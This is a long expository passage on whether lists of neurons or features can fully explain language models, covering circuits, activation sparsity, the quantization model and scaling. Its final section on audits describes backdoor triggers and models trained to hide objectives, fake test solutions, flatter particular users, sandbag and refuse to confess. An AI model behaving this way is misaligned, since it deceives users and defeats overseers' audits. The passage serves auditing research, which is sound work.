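where SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. The neuron then adds a fixed vector, multiplied by a, to the token's vector. If a is negative, it adds the opposite vector.

### Choosing between "has" and "have"

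Arora and colleagues looked for the neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses to make a verb agree with its subject. Their test sentences follow four templates. One produces openings like "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have", not "has". Let m be the model's score for the right verb form minus its score for the wrong one, averaged over the test sentences.

To test a circuit C, they fix every neuron outside it at its average activation and measure the result, m(C). They also measure m(M) for the intact model, m(∅) with all the neurons fixed, and m(M∖C) with only the circuit's neurons fixed. Then

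faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

completeness = [m(M∖C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)].

Suppose m is 4 for the intact model and 0 with every neuron fixed. If the circuit alone gives 3.8 and the model without it gives 0.2, faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness is 0.05. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a lower completeness score is better, despite the name. The completeness score helps reveal spare components, like the backup heads in GPT-2 small, which would keep m high after the main circuit was removed.

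About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect scores on both measures. A neuron counts separately at each token position, so the number of different neurons may be lower.

Earlier studies had made neuron circuits look much larger, partly because they treated each entry of a layer's output vector as a neuron. A matrix produces that vector by mixing the neurons' activations. This spreads one neuron's effect over many entries, so a circuit needs a lot of them. When Arora and colleagues used the activations before mixing, circuits shrank by a factor of about 100. They got similar results with two of Google's Gemma 2 models.

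### How the method picks neurons

Ablating the neurons one at a time would take hundreds of thousands of runs, so Arora and colleagues estimate each neuron's effect from a gradient, the rate at which m changes as the neuron's activation changes. They pair each sentence with a copy in which the subject has changed from singular to plural or the reverse. A neuron's score is

(activation on the original − activation on the copy) × gradient.

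In a linear network, this would exactly equal the effect of swapping one activation for the other, but real networks aren't linear. Integrated gradients, a common remedy, averages the gradient over several steps between the two activations. Here it took ten backward passes through the model.

Relevance patching (RelP) treats three non-linear parts of the model as constants, fixed at the values they have on the sentence being analyzed. These are the scale in each normalization step, the factor by which SiLU multiplies the gate, and the attention pattern, which sets how much each token takes from the others. Everything left is linear except the product of gate and value.

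RelP halves the gradient at every such product, because otherwise scores would double each time a path went through another MLP layer. For example, suppose the gate is 2, the value is 3 and the frozen factor is 1, so the activation is 6. Multiplying the gate and the value by their gradients and adding the results gives 2 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 12, which is twice the activation.

With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of sparse autoencoder features. RelP closed the gap.

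RelP freezes the attention pattern, so it doesn't count a neuron's effect on where later heads attend, such as when a neuron marks the subject so that a head can find it. But Arora and colleagues test the finished circuits in the original model, where attention responds normally, and the near-perfect scores suggest that RelP missed little that matters for these sentences. The heads stay switched on throughout, so the 200 neurons are only the MLP part of the mechanism, and the list doesn't show how information about the subject reaches the verb.

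### What the 200 neurons explain

Arora and colleagues chose each circuit using 300 sentence pairs and tested it on 40 others from the same template. They also tried choosing neurons without the paired copies, which ordinary text lacks, and neurons still did well. But the sentences came from the same templates, so the circuits still cover only a few sentence patterns.

The measure m also narrows the question because it compares two forms of one verb, so anything that raises or lowers both equally cancels out. A circuit could get a perfect score even if it made both forms very unlikely. Mean ablation has a similar effect, because neurons fixed at their averages still supply whatever the sentences have in common, such as the information that a verb comes next. The 200 neurons therefore explain why the model predicts the plural rather than the singular, but not why it predicts a verb.

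When Arora and colleagues set ablated neurons to zero instead, neurons still gave the smallest circuits and RelP still beat integrated gradients. The figure of 200, however, comes from the test with averages.

A list of neurons also leaves out how they affect one another. To map the connections, Arora and colleagues started with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and used RelP to estimate how much each contributed to the others. They needed about 100,000 connections to get above 80% faithfulness. Reading them at ten seconds each would take about 280 hours, and they cover only how the model chooses between two forms of a verb.

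### Keeping only the strongest activations

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, tested sparsity in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B without choosing a task. In this mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer consists of many small blocks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The chosen experts have 4,096 neurons per layer. When the researchers kept the 320 strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero, the model's loss rose by just 2.9%.

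Each layer of the model also has a shared expert that is active for every token, and the test left it untouched. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, reports that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons when the shared expert is counted. This implies that the shared expert has about 500 neurons per layer, more than the 320 that the test kept. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%.

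A small average rise in loss can include large errors on a few tokens. If the loss is 2 per token, a 2.9% rise is 0.058. That could be a slight drop in confidence on every token, or a rise of 5.8 on one token in a hundred and none on the rest. A rise of 5.8 means the probability of the right token has fallen by a factor of about 330.

The 320 neurons also change from token to token, and finding them requires computing all 4,096 activations first. Each list is therefore local to one token and one layer. A neuron too weak to keep on one token may be among the strongest on the next, so a global list has to include it.

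Mixture-of-experts models may be an easy case. *The Expert Strikes Back* found that expert neurons are consistently less polysemantic (less likely to respond to several unrelated things) than neurons in dense models. The router may account for some of this, because it determines which tokens reach an expert's neurons. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a simple clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. They haven't yet tried this on the Qwen model. They also report that larger models need more neurons per token.

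Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, at first got a less favourable result with Gemma 3 4B, a dense model. When they kept only the strongest activations, the remaining neurons reconstructed the MLP output worse than a constant guess, and the model's predictions changed a lot. After they trained a linear correction for the output, the predictions were closer to the original model's than with transcoders, though transcoders still reconstructed the MLP output more accurately. They take this as evidence that some of what transcoders capture doesn't matter to the model's behaviour. The correction makes a complete list harder to write, because it is a full matrix of learned numbers that would also need explaining.

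### Whether each neuron has one job

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons have a clear meaning. Cammarata treats each neuron as two poles, one for positive and one for negative activations. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

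The essay disputes superposition, the usual explanation for neurons that seem to mix unrelated things. Under this explanation, a network short of space will combine concepts almost arbitrarily, as long as they don't interfere. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found what became a standard example, an image model in which a car feature seemed to spread into neurons for dogs. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination.

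The proposed alternative is recursive generalization, in which a neuron's new jobs develop from its old ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron had two unrelated jobs. On this account, networks with less capacity learn broader categories, such as one neuron for all cars, instead of arbitrary mixtures.

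If Cammarata is right, a neuron's meanings are connected, which would make them easier to find. But the neuron's entry in a list would be no shorter. An entry that read "detects *iy*" would be wrong about "do it yourself", even if one meaning grew out of the other.

The 90% figure also depends on judgement. Cammarata notes that it changes depending on what the reader counts as one thing and how weak an activation they consider. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its apparently unrelated activations turned out to come just before the word "boat". The tool had missed this connection because it looked only at earlier text. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns against relying too heavily on a single score.

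Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with transcoder features in Gemma 3 4B. Neurons were about as easy to tell apart as features when judged by their strongest activations, but their scores fell noticeably further than the features' scores when the examples came from the whole range of activations, including weak ones. Neurons also lacked some specific meanings. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers picked the neuron and the transcoder feature that best detected it, then checked the text that activated each most strongly. The feature was responding to the phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the neuron in almost none.

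Their other main finding was that, in the later layers of the models they studied, about half of the activity in transcoders came from features that closely matched a single neuron. When they retrained a transcoder from a different random start, these features tended to return, while the others varied more. So an analyst who reads a transcoder is often reading neurons anyway.

### Predicting a neuron from its description

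Someone who reads a description of a neuron may think they understand it, so Tigges and colleagues tested whether descriptions could predict anything. AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a short text about it. Another model then used that text in several tests:

- **Detection.** The model had to judge whether a passage would make the neuron fire. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text.
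- **Simulation.** It predicted the neuron's activation token by token, where activations were strong. Using these predictions in place of the real activations undid 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the damage that could be undone.
- **Writing new text.** The description was good enough to produce passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

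The detection result is weaker than it sounds, because random text seldom resembles what a neuron responds to. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 1,000, and the model is right 95% of the time whether or not the neuron fires. In 1,000 passages, the model would correctly flag about one and wrongly flag about 50.

The simulation result bears more directly on a complete list, because such a list has to reproduce what the network does. Recovering 73% of the damage from a single neuron is impressive for a short description, but explaining a whole prediction would require replacing hundreds of neurons at once. The errors might cancel, or they might build up from layer to layer, as in the proofs about small networks.

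Tigges and colleagues also grouped each neuron's activations into modes, by which parts of the model drive the neuron and which use its output. Most neurons have one mode, or one that matters far more than the rest. The exceptions include a neuron for Colorado with a rare mode for tornadoes. A description of this neuron that left out tornadoes would pass nearly every test on ordinary text.

### What a neuron adds

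The evidence so far mostly concerns what makes a neuron fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, looks instead at what the neuron contributes. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on two unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. It pushes the model towards "John" in both cases, because the tool is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is attributed to John. An automatic description of when this neuron fires doesn't mention John.

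This works because a neuron can only add its one vector or the opposite. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* therefore describes a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, and that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

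The 1% is a share of sampled cases, while Cammarata's 90% is a share of poles, so neither figure confirms the other. The John neuron also shows that a full entry must include both when the neuron fires and what it adds. Its output is simple, but someone who knew only the output couldn't predict that a question about password cracking would activate it.

### From readable neurons to a readable computation

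Even an analyst who understood every neuron would still have to work out what the neurons do together. Shone and Dunlap usually had to alter many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. Most of those neurons stood for something connected with the fact, so an analyst can recognize them, but no single entry in the list contains the fact itself.

Arora and colleagues traced one such case in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 neurons with high scores and picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one that makes the model name a capital. When the researchers suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states. Changing a group's activations altered the model's top answer for every group except the one for the concept of a state.

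This is good evidence that the 23 neurons do roughly what their descriptions suggest, but weaker evidence about the other 234. The researchers also left out 12 neurons that were active on every task they tried, because these gave no information specific to the question. Leaving them out makes the circuit easier to read, but a complete list would have to include them, since they may still affect the output.

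Addition is a harder test of the descriptions. Arora and colleagues gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons that track the last digit of the answer. One neuron's scores separated sums ending in 1 from the others almost perfectly, but its automatic description is about the word "and" before lists. The description of another neuron, which tracks sums ending in 7, mentions years in discussions of US presidents. Both descriptions may be accurate for ordinary text, but a reader would not guess from them that these neurons help the model add.

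Goodfire's approach might avoid some of these mistakes, because it considers how the rest of the model uses a neuron. The number of neurons is a separate problem. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many for a person to interpret easily, and they recommend grouping them. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) searches for such groups.

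Another objection is that Goodfire's results may depend on the text it used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (LessWrong, 2026), testingthewaters asks whether they would hold for gibberish, malicious prompts, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. Goodfire did test newly written text from outside its corpus, but a model wrote that text starting from the neuron's description. The test is therefore suited to finding stronger examples of a neuron's known job and is unlikely to reveal an unknown one.

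## How the list grows with prompts and model size

The list for a whole model can be long even if the list for each prediction is short. Suppose each of 1,000 prompts needs 200 neurons. The combined list has 200 entries if all the prompts use the same neurons, and 200,000 if no two prompts share any. The larger number is more than two fifths of the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The length of the combined list depends on how many new parts each additional prompt adds.

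### Groups of neurons that recur

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Igor Shilov and colleagues at Goodfire looked for recurring groups in Llama 3.1 8B without choosing any tasks beforehand. They used ten million prompts, half from educational web pages and the rest from Wikipedia and mathematical text. Their method has four steps:

1. Score each neuron at the prompt's last token by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the log probability of the model's top prediction. Ignore the sign, and keep the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers.
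2. Link two neurons if they appear together on at least five prompts, and far more often than their separate frequencies would predict.
3. Divide the linked neurons into groups, called communities, with a standard clustering algorithm. Repeat this at six settings, from coarse to fine, and keep groups of up to 128 neurons.
4. Test the communities on another ten million prompts by setting activations to zero.

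The tests measure changes in the prediction by KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. A community explains a set of layers on a given prompt if it passes three tests. Removing its neurons from those layers must give a divergence of at least 0.7 (necessity), and removing all the other MLP neurons there must give at most 0.2 (sufficiency). Removing both must also give at least 0.7, because otherwise any group could pass the sufficiency test in layers that hardly affect the prediction. A few "always on" neurons, which score highly on more than a fifth of prompts, are left in place in the second and third tests.

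One community consists of six neurons, each in a different layer, that make the model choose a word starting with a vowel after "an". Given "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction is "essential", with a probability of 75%, but without the six neurons it is "crucial", at 33%. Over 8,000 prompts ending in "an", removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping only those six plus four always-on neurons, out of the 86,016 in the six layers, gave 0.053.

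The six neurons partly duplicate one another, like the backup heads in GPT-2 small. When the rest of their layers were switched off, removing any one of the six made almost no difference, but removing three particular neurons raised the average divergence to 2.20. Other communities are less redundant. In one that copies names from earlier in the prompt, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

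The table shows how many of the new prompts had at least one community that passed all the tests.

| Layers that a single community explains | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| at least 1 | 10.3% |
| at least 4 | 8.7% |
| at least 12 | 3.3% |

These figures are for partial explanations. In the first row, a prompt counts as explained if a community accounts for what the neurons in one of the model's 32 layers contribute, while the attention heads and the neurons in all the other layers stay on. Some of the coverage may also be due to chance, because communities with shuffled members still explained about 3% of prompts.

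Coverage grows slowly as the list gets longer. At one of the six settings, ten communities cover about 1.5% of prompts. All the communities at that setting, including more than 5,000 that each explain at least ten prompts, cover only 5.7%. A smaller experiment with about a million prompts had already reached 9.9% coverage across settings, so more text of the same kind might not add much.

A language model sorted the communities by what they do. Common phrases such as "each other" account for 42% of the communities and 31% of the prompts the communities explain. Grammar accounts for 3% of the communities but 15% of the prompts, since rules such as the one for "an" apply to all kinds of text. Retrieval and computation, which include arithmetic and copying from the prompt, account for 3% of the prompts. Shilov and colleagues suggest that a network may benefit from reserving a few neurons for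 frequent tasks that need a precise answer. But frequent behaviours are also easier for their method to find.

A better method might explain more. This one looks only at the last token, so it misses neurons that prepare information earlier in the prompt. It also puts each neuron in only one group at each setting, although a neuron may do several things.

### Neuron counts in larger models

The number of neurons per token also changes with model size. In a study of 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, inneratom-ai allowed loss to rise by at most 2.9%, the figure from Goodfire's test. They then found how many of the strongest activations they had to keep on each token for each model to stay within that limit.

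In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it still needed about 20 times as many.

| Family | Parameters | Neurons per token | Rise | Approximate rise per doubling of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× | 1.6× |
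| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× | 1.5× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× | 1.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× | 1.2× |

The last column, calculated from the smallest and largest model in each family, shows that much of the difference between families comes from the range of sizes tested. The largest Gemma 3 model is 100 times the size of the smallest, while the largest Granite model is only four times the size of the smallest.

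These counts are far higher than the 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues needed for the contrast between "has" and "have", partly because they cover the whole prediction. They may also be too high because the method ranks neurons by how strongly they activate, and a strong activation may have little effect on the next word. When Shilov and colleagues ranked neurons by activation alone, their communities covered less than 3% of prompts, compared with 9.9% when they included the gradient.

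The fixed percentage may also exaggerate the growth. Larger models usually have lower loss, so a 2.9% rise is a smaller absolute error and a stricter target. The counts don't measure how much the neurons overlap from one token to the next.

The share follows the same trend under a different measure. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) measured what fraction of its activations a model can lose while keeping 99% of its accuracy on a set of standard tests. Across the Gemma 3, Llama and Qwen2.5 families, larger models could generally lose a larger fraction, though size alone didn't determine how much.

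A long list would be less of a problem if analysts could reuse entries from one model in another. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, looked for neurons that would allow this. They ran pairs of language models on the same ten million tokens and matched a neuron in one model with a neuron in the other if each was the other's closest counterpart, measured by the correlation between their activations. They call the matched neurons Rosetta neurons and found hardly any in untrained networks.

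The number of Rosetta neurons grew as a power of the total number of neurons, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. The models ranged from about 40,000 neurons to 2 million, a factor of 50. Over that range, these exponents imply 7 to 15 times as many Rosetta neurons, while their share of the total falls to between a seventh and a third of what it was. Larger models therefore have more neurons that analysts could describe once and recognize elsewhere, but these make up a smaller share of the model. Rosetta neurons also became more selective in larger models, meaning each one's output favoured a smaller set of words, while the other neurons stayed much less selective.

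### The quantization model

The slow growth in coverage would make sense if text called for a huge number of rarely used skills. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose a hypothesis of this kind, in which networks learn separate units called quanta, starting with the most frequently used. A quantum might be a fact, an algorithm or some other basic skill, and a network either has it or doesn't. If this is right, they write, "understanding a network reduces to enumerating its quanta".

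They also assume that the frequencies follow a power law. The k-th most used skill has frequency

p_k = k^−(1+α) / ζ(1+α),

where ζ(1+α) is the constant that makes all the frequencies add up to 1. After the K most used skills, the share of skill use that remains is the sum of p_k over all k greater than K. Replacing the sum with an integral gives

share left ≈ K^−α / (α·ζ(1+α)).

For the values of α used here, the denominator is between 1 and 1.31, so the share left is roughly K^−α.

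Michaud and colleagues use this formula to explain scaling laws, the regular fall in loss as models grow. If each skill takes up C parameters, a network with N parameters learns N/C skills, and the part of its loss from missing skills falls as N^−α. They measured α at about 0.083 on the six smallest of seven Pythia models, but the largest didn't fit the trend.

The same formula gives the length of a list that leaves out a chosen share of skill use.

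| Share left out | α = 0.5 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.083 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 580 | 2,400 |
| 10% | 60 | 6 billion | 6 × 10^11 |
| 1% | 6,000 | 6 × 10^19 | 7 × 10^23 |

Cutting the omitted share by a factor of ten makes the list 10^(1/α) times longer, which is 100 times when α is 0.5 and ten billion times when α is 0.1. Anthropic's dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million entries. If each entry were one skill, even a list that long would leave out about 23% of skill use with α at 0.083.

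These lengths count all the skills that text calls for. A particular model's list ends with the last skill it has learned, and no model contains 10^23 skills. If a model has learned a billion skills and α is 0.083, its complete list has a billion entries, and a list that covers 99% of its skill use still needs about 560 million. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, a model with ten times as many parameters has a list ten times as long.

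### Evidence for and against separate skills

Michaud and colleagues first tested the model on artificial data with 500 separate tasks, whose frequencies followed a power law. Each task was to find the parity of a different set of three bits. Small networks learned each task suddenly, and roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. This shows that separate skills can produce a smooth scaling law, but the data was designed to require separate skills.

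The evidence from real text is weaker. "The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" took 10,000 predictions from the smallest Pythia model and grouped those whose losses had similar gradients, assuming that similar gradients come from similar mechanisms. In one group, the model was continuing a numerical sequence. When the groups were ranked by size, their sizes fell with a slope of −1.24 on a logarithmic plot, compared with the −1.08 the theory predicts. The paper puts the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so it considers the two slopes compatible.

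That uncertainty greatly affects the estimated length of the list. A slope of −1.44 implies that about 20,000 skills would cover 99% of use, while a slope of −1.04 implies more than 10^49. The method also gave a slope of about −1.1 on the artificial data, where the true value was −1.4.

The theory of Dravid and colleagues suggests another value of α. It assumes that the importance of features falls as r^−β, where r is a feature's rank, and predicts that the number of Rosetta neurons grows as N^(1/β), where N is the total number of neurons. Their measured exponents imply that β is between about 1.4 and 2. If importance were the same as frequency of use, α would be between 0.4 and 1. Importance also depends on how much a feature improves predictions, so this range doesn't contradict the figure of 0.083, but no single value of α deserves much trust.

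The assumption that skills are separate units may be wrong. If each prediction depended on one skill, its loss should drop sharply at one model size. Michaud and colleagues found that the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes. They suggest that most predictions combine several skills, but acknowledge that learning might be gradual.

Later work gives the hypothesis mixed support. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) supports it by deriving a power-law distribution of subtasks from percolation, a physics model of how random links join points into clusters. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the hypothesis to derive a scaling law that combines model size with the amount of unique text. But *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that a rival account, the Domino model, seems to fit published scaling laws better. The quantization model predicts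 that loss falls with training steps at an exponent of α/(1+α), which is lower than the exponent for parameters, while the Domino model predicts that the two exponents are equal. For Pythia, the quantization model predicts an exponent of 0.077 for training steps, but Michaud and colleagues measured values between 0.037 and 0.06.

Skills also don't seem to be independent. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked 91 simple tasks during the training of models from four families. Different models reached a fixed level of accuracy on the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, which fits the idea of a common sequence of skills. But tasks that combine two operations, such as putting a verb in its "-ing" form and then in capitals, usually came after the individual operations. The quantization model doesn't include such dependencies.

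Dependencies could make a list much shorter. With 100 basic operations, there are 10,000 ways to do two in sequence. If a model handles all of these by reusing 100 parts, an analyst needs to list only the parts and how the model chains them. The order in which skills appear during training doesn't show that a model reuses parts in this way. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) finds that a skill often doesn't correspond to a neat set of removable components, which would make the parts harder to list.

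### Results depend on the text

All these counts and coverage figures come from particular collections of text. testingthewaters argues that this matters because such research was originally meant to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour. On this view, a theory of a model should predict its behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and a simple test is whether we can predict more from an explanation than from reading the prompt. The "an" community adds little by this standard, since anyone who reads English would expect the next word to start with a vowel. Besides the unusual prompts mentioned earlier, testingthewaters proposes testing the system prompts and constitutions that developers emphasize late in training.

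No one replied to the post on LessWrong, but the community study partly addresses its concern. Shilov and colleagues added about half a million prompts to their ordinary text, including code in 16 programming languages, quiz questions and passages that switch language. They didn't include gibberish or malicious prompts, and they report that the communities they find depend on the text they use.

Other results support the objection more directly. Dravid and colleagues took two neurons that responded to JavaScript in one collection of text, one of them a Rosetta neuron, and used each to pick out JavaScript from a separate collection of code in several languages. The Rosetta neuron scored 0.98 out of a perfect 1. The other scored 0.09, hardly better than the 0.06 for random selection, apparently because it also responded to related languages and web code in general. On the original text, "responds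 to JavaScript" would have seemed a reasonable description of both neurons.

Sparsity also varies with the text. Szatkowski and colleagues found that the share of activations a model could lose differed considerably between tasks. In LLaDA-8B, a language model that fills in a whole passage over several steps, that share ranged from 51% on one common-sense test to 83% on another. They conclude that a threshold chosen on one dataset may not work on others.

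If the tail of rare behaviours is long, adding more ordinary text improves coverage only slowly. The community method needs two neurons to appear together on at least five of ten million prompts, so it will usually miss a behaviour that occurs less than once in two million. If skill frequencies followed the quantization model with α at 0.083, about 63,000 skills would be common enough to find, and they would account for about 62% of skill use. A hundred million prompts would raise that to about 68%. Deliberately unusual text could reveal rare behaviours with far fewer prompts, but only if the analyst can guess what kind of text triggers them.

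## What a complete list would tell an auditor about hidden behaviours

Auditors rarely know what would trigger a hidden behaviour. With a complete list they wouldn't need to, because they could argue as follows:

1. On every input the model will receive, the list reproduces its output to within some error.
2. That error is too small to hide a harmful output.
3. The auditor has correctly judged each entry in the list to be harmless.
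4. Harmless entries never combine to produce harm.

If all these premises are true, the model will never produce a harmful output, even on prompts that nobody has tried. The reasoning is valid, but any one of the premises can be false even when the others are true.

### A trigger of three tokens

Suppose a language model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and writes normal code unless three particular tokens appear in a row. When they do, it writes code with a security hole. There are 100,000³, or 10¹⁵, possible sequences of three tokens.

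An auditor takes an ordinary prompt, divides it into ten phrases and runs the model on all 1,024 masked versions. Masking only removes phrases, so none of the versions contains the trigger. The resulting list of interactions may be short and match all 1,024 outputs exactly, but a model without the secret rule would have produced the same list.

Suppose the auditor obtains a prompt that contains the trigger, perhaps from incident records. The auditor treats the three tokens as three parts and measures the log odds of insecure code. The log odds stay the same when one or two of the tokens are visible and rise by 14 when all three are. Eight runs of the model are enough to establish that the rule is a single AND interaction of order three, with a strength of 14. The rule is very simple, but that doesn't help anyone find it before they have a prompt containing the trigger.

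As with the secret password, random testing is unlikely to find the rule. If an auditor tried a billion prompts of 1,000 random tokens each, the chance that any of them included the trigger would be about 0.1%. If the three tokens could appear anywhere in the prompt and in any order, about one random prompt in a million would contain them all, and testing would soon find the rule. But someone who wants to hide a rule can choose a longer trigger.

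In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to switch off hidden triggers in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters by adding a fixed direction to each model's activations. A direction built from six general questions worked no better than a random one. Building it from the trigger itself worked better, but a real user wouldn't know the trigger.

A trigger can also be a situation. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. An auditor could write prompts set in 2032, but only after thinking of the date as a possible trigger.

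A list of internal parts has an advantage over a list of interactions for finding hidden behaviours, because the weights that detect a trigger are in the model whether or not the trigger is in the prompt. A list of every neuron therefore includes the neurons that respond to the trigger. But researchers usually describe a neuron from text that activates it, and they may have no such text for a neuron that responds only to the trigger.

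### Errors, misjudged entries and combinations

Researchers usually report a list's average error, which is a poor measure of how well the list captures rare behaviour. Suppose the list predicts the probability of a harmful output, and its average error is ε. The share of inputs on which it is wrong by at least h can then be as high as ε/h. With an average error of 0.001, the list could be wrong by 0.5 or more on one input in 500.

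*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that people query language models billions of times a day, so even very rare behaviours will occur. For a model that answers a billion prompts a day, the average error would have to be below 5 × 10^−10 to guarantee, on average, fewer than one error of 0.5 or more per day. Even this guarantee would hold only if the day's prompts resembled those used to measure the error. The audit argument therefore needs a limit on the error for every input, rather than on the average.

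One way around this is to run the list in place of the model. A commenter on Neel Nanda's *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) suggests that someone who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part, leaving out anything hidden in the remaining 0.1%. Differences from the original model would then make the system less capable but not less safe. Existing lists, including the replacement model built from transcoders, are far too inaccurate for this.

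In another reply in that discussion, a commenter objects that the part people think they understand could also hide something. The exact numerical strengths of a sparse autoencoder's entries could carry information missing from the labels.

An auditor can misjudge entries even when the list is accurate. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained models to have hidden behaviours and had AI agents look for them. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected. A sparse autoencoder showed an active entry for the input and output formats of programming competitions, which is closely related to the behaviour. But a format specification isn't suspicious unless the auditor already has the right hypothesis, and the agents went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code without finding the behaviour.

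Another of their models gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and normal feedback to everyone else. A feature list for this model might have one entry for people who work at Anthropic and another for praise. Both would be harmless in most models, but in this one the first activates the second. An auditor checking every combination of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B would have about 10^11 pairs and 10^16 triples to go through. A program could discard the many combinations that have no effect, but as the 3-SAT construction showed, there is probably no fast general way to work out what a long list of simple rules can do together.

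### Audits of models with planted behaviours

Nobody has a complete list for a language model, so no experiment has tested the whole argument. Researchers have tested whether partial lists and other tools help an auditor find a behaviour that someone planted.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic organized an auditing game. They gave a model the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how its training scored answers, and trained it to conceal this. Sheshadri and colleagues recount that three of the four teams discovered the objective. In another 2025 game, the models deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities, and auditors who could see only inputs and outputs failed to identify them. Such games are hard to repeat because players who know the answer can't play again. Four teams are also too few to show which tools helped the teams succeed.

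AuditBench uses AI agents as the auditors, so researchers can repeat the game as often as they like. It has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B with 14 hidden behaviours among them, including flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. To plant each behaviour, Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models on example conversations and others on documents that describe the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, some using only good examples of not confessing and others using a method called KTO, which also penalized examples of confessions.

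The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target, and in most runs it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. The auditor made 16 attempts at every target model with each of the 13 set-ups, for a total of more than 11,000 audits.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
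| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from an automated tester, Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target continues raw text outside the chat format. Prefilling means writing the first words of the target's answer for it. The helper model made these tools effective by producing many varied prompts. Without the helper, agents often neglected the tools, and in two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, they never used it.

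The best three tools need no access to the model's internals. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, although there were exceptions. One group of models criticized proposals to regulate AI, but only when discussing specific legislation. For one of these models, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts when it could only chat with the model, and in 8 of 16 when it also had a sparse autoencoder, which showed active features for AI governance and regulation. With each of three other tools, it succeeded 14 or 15 times.

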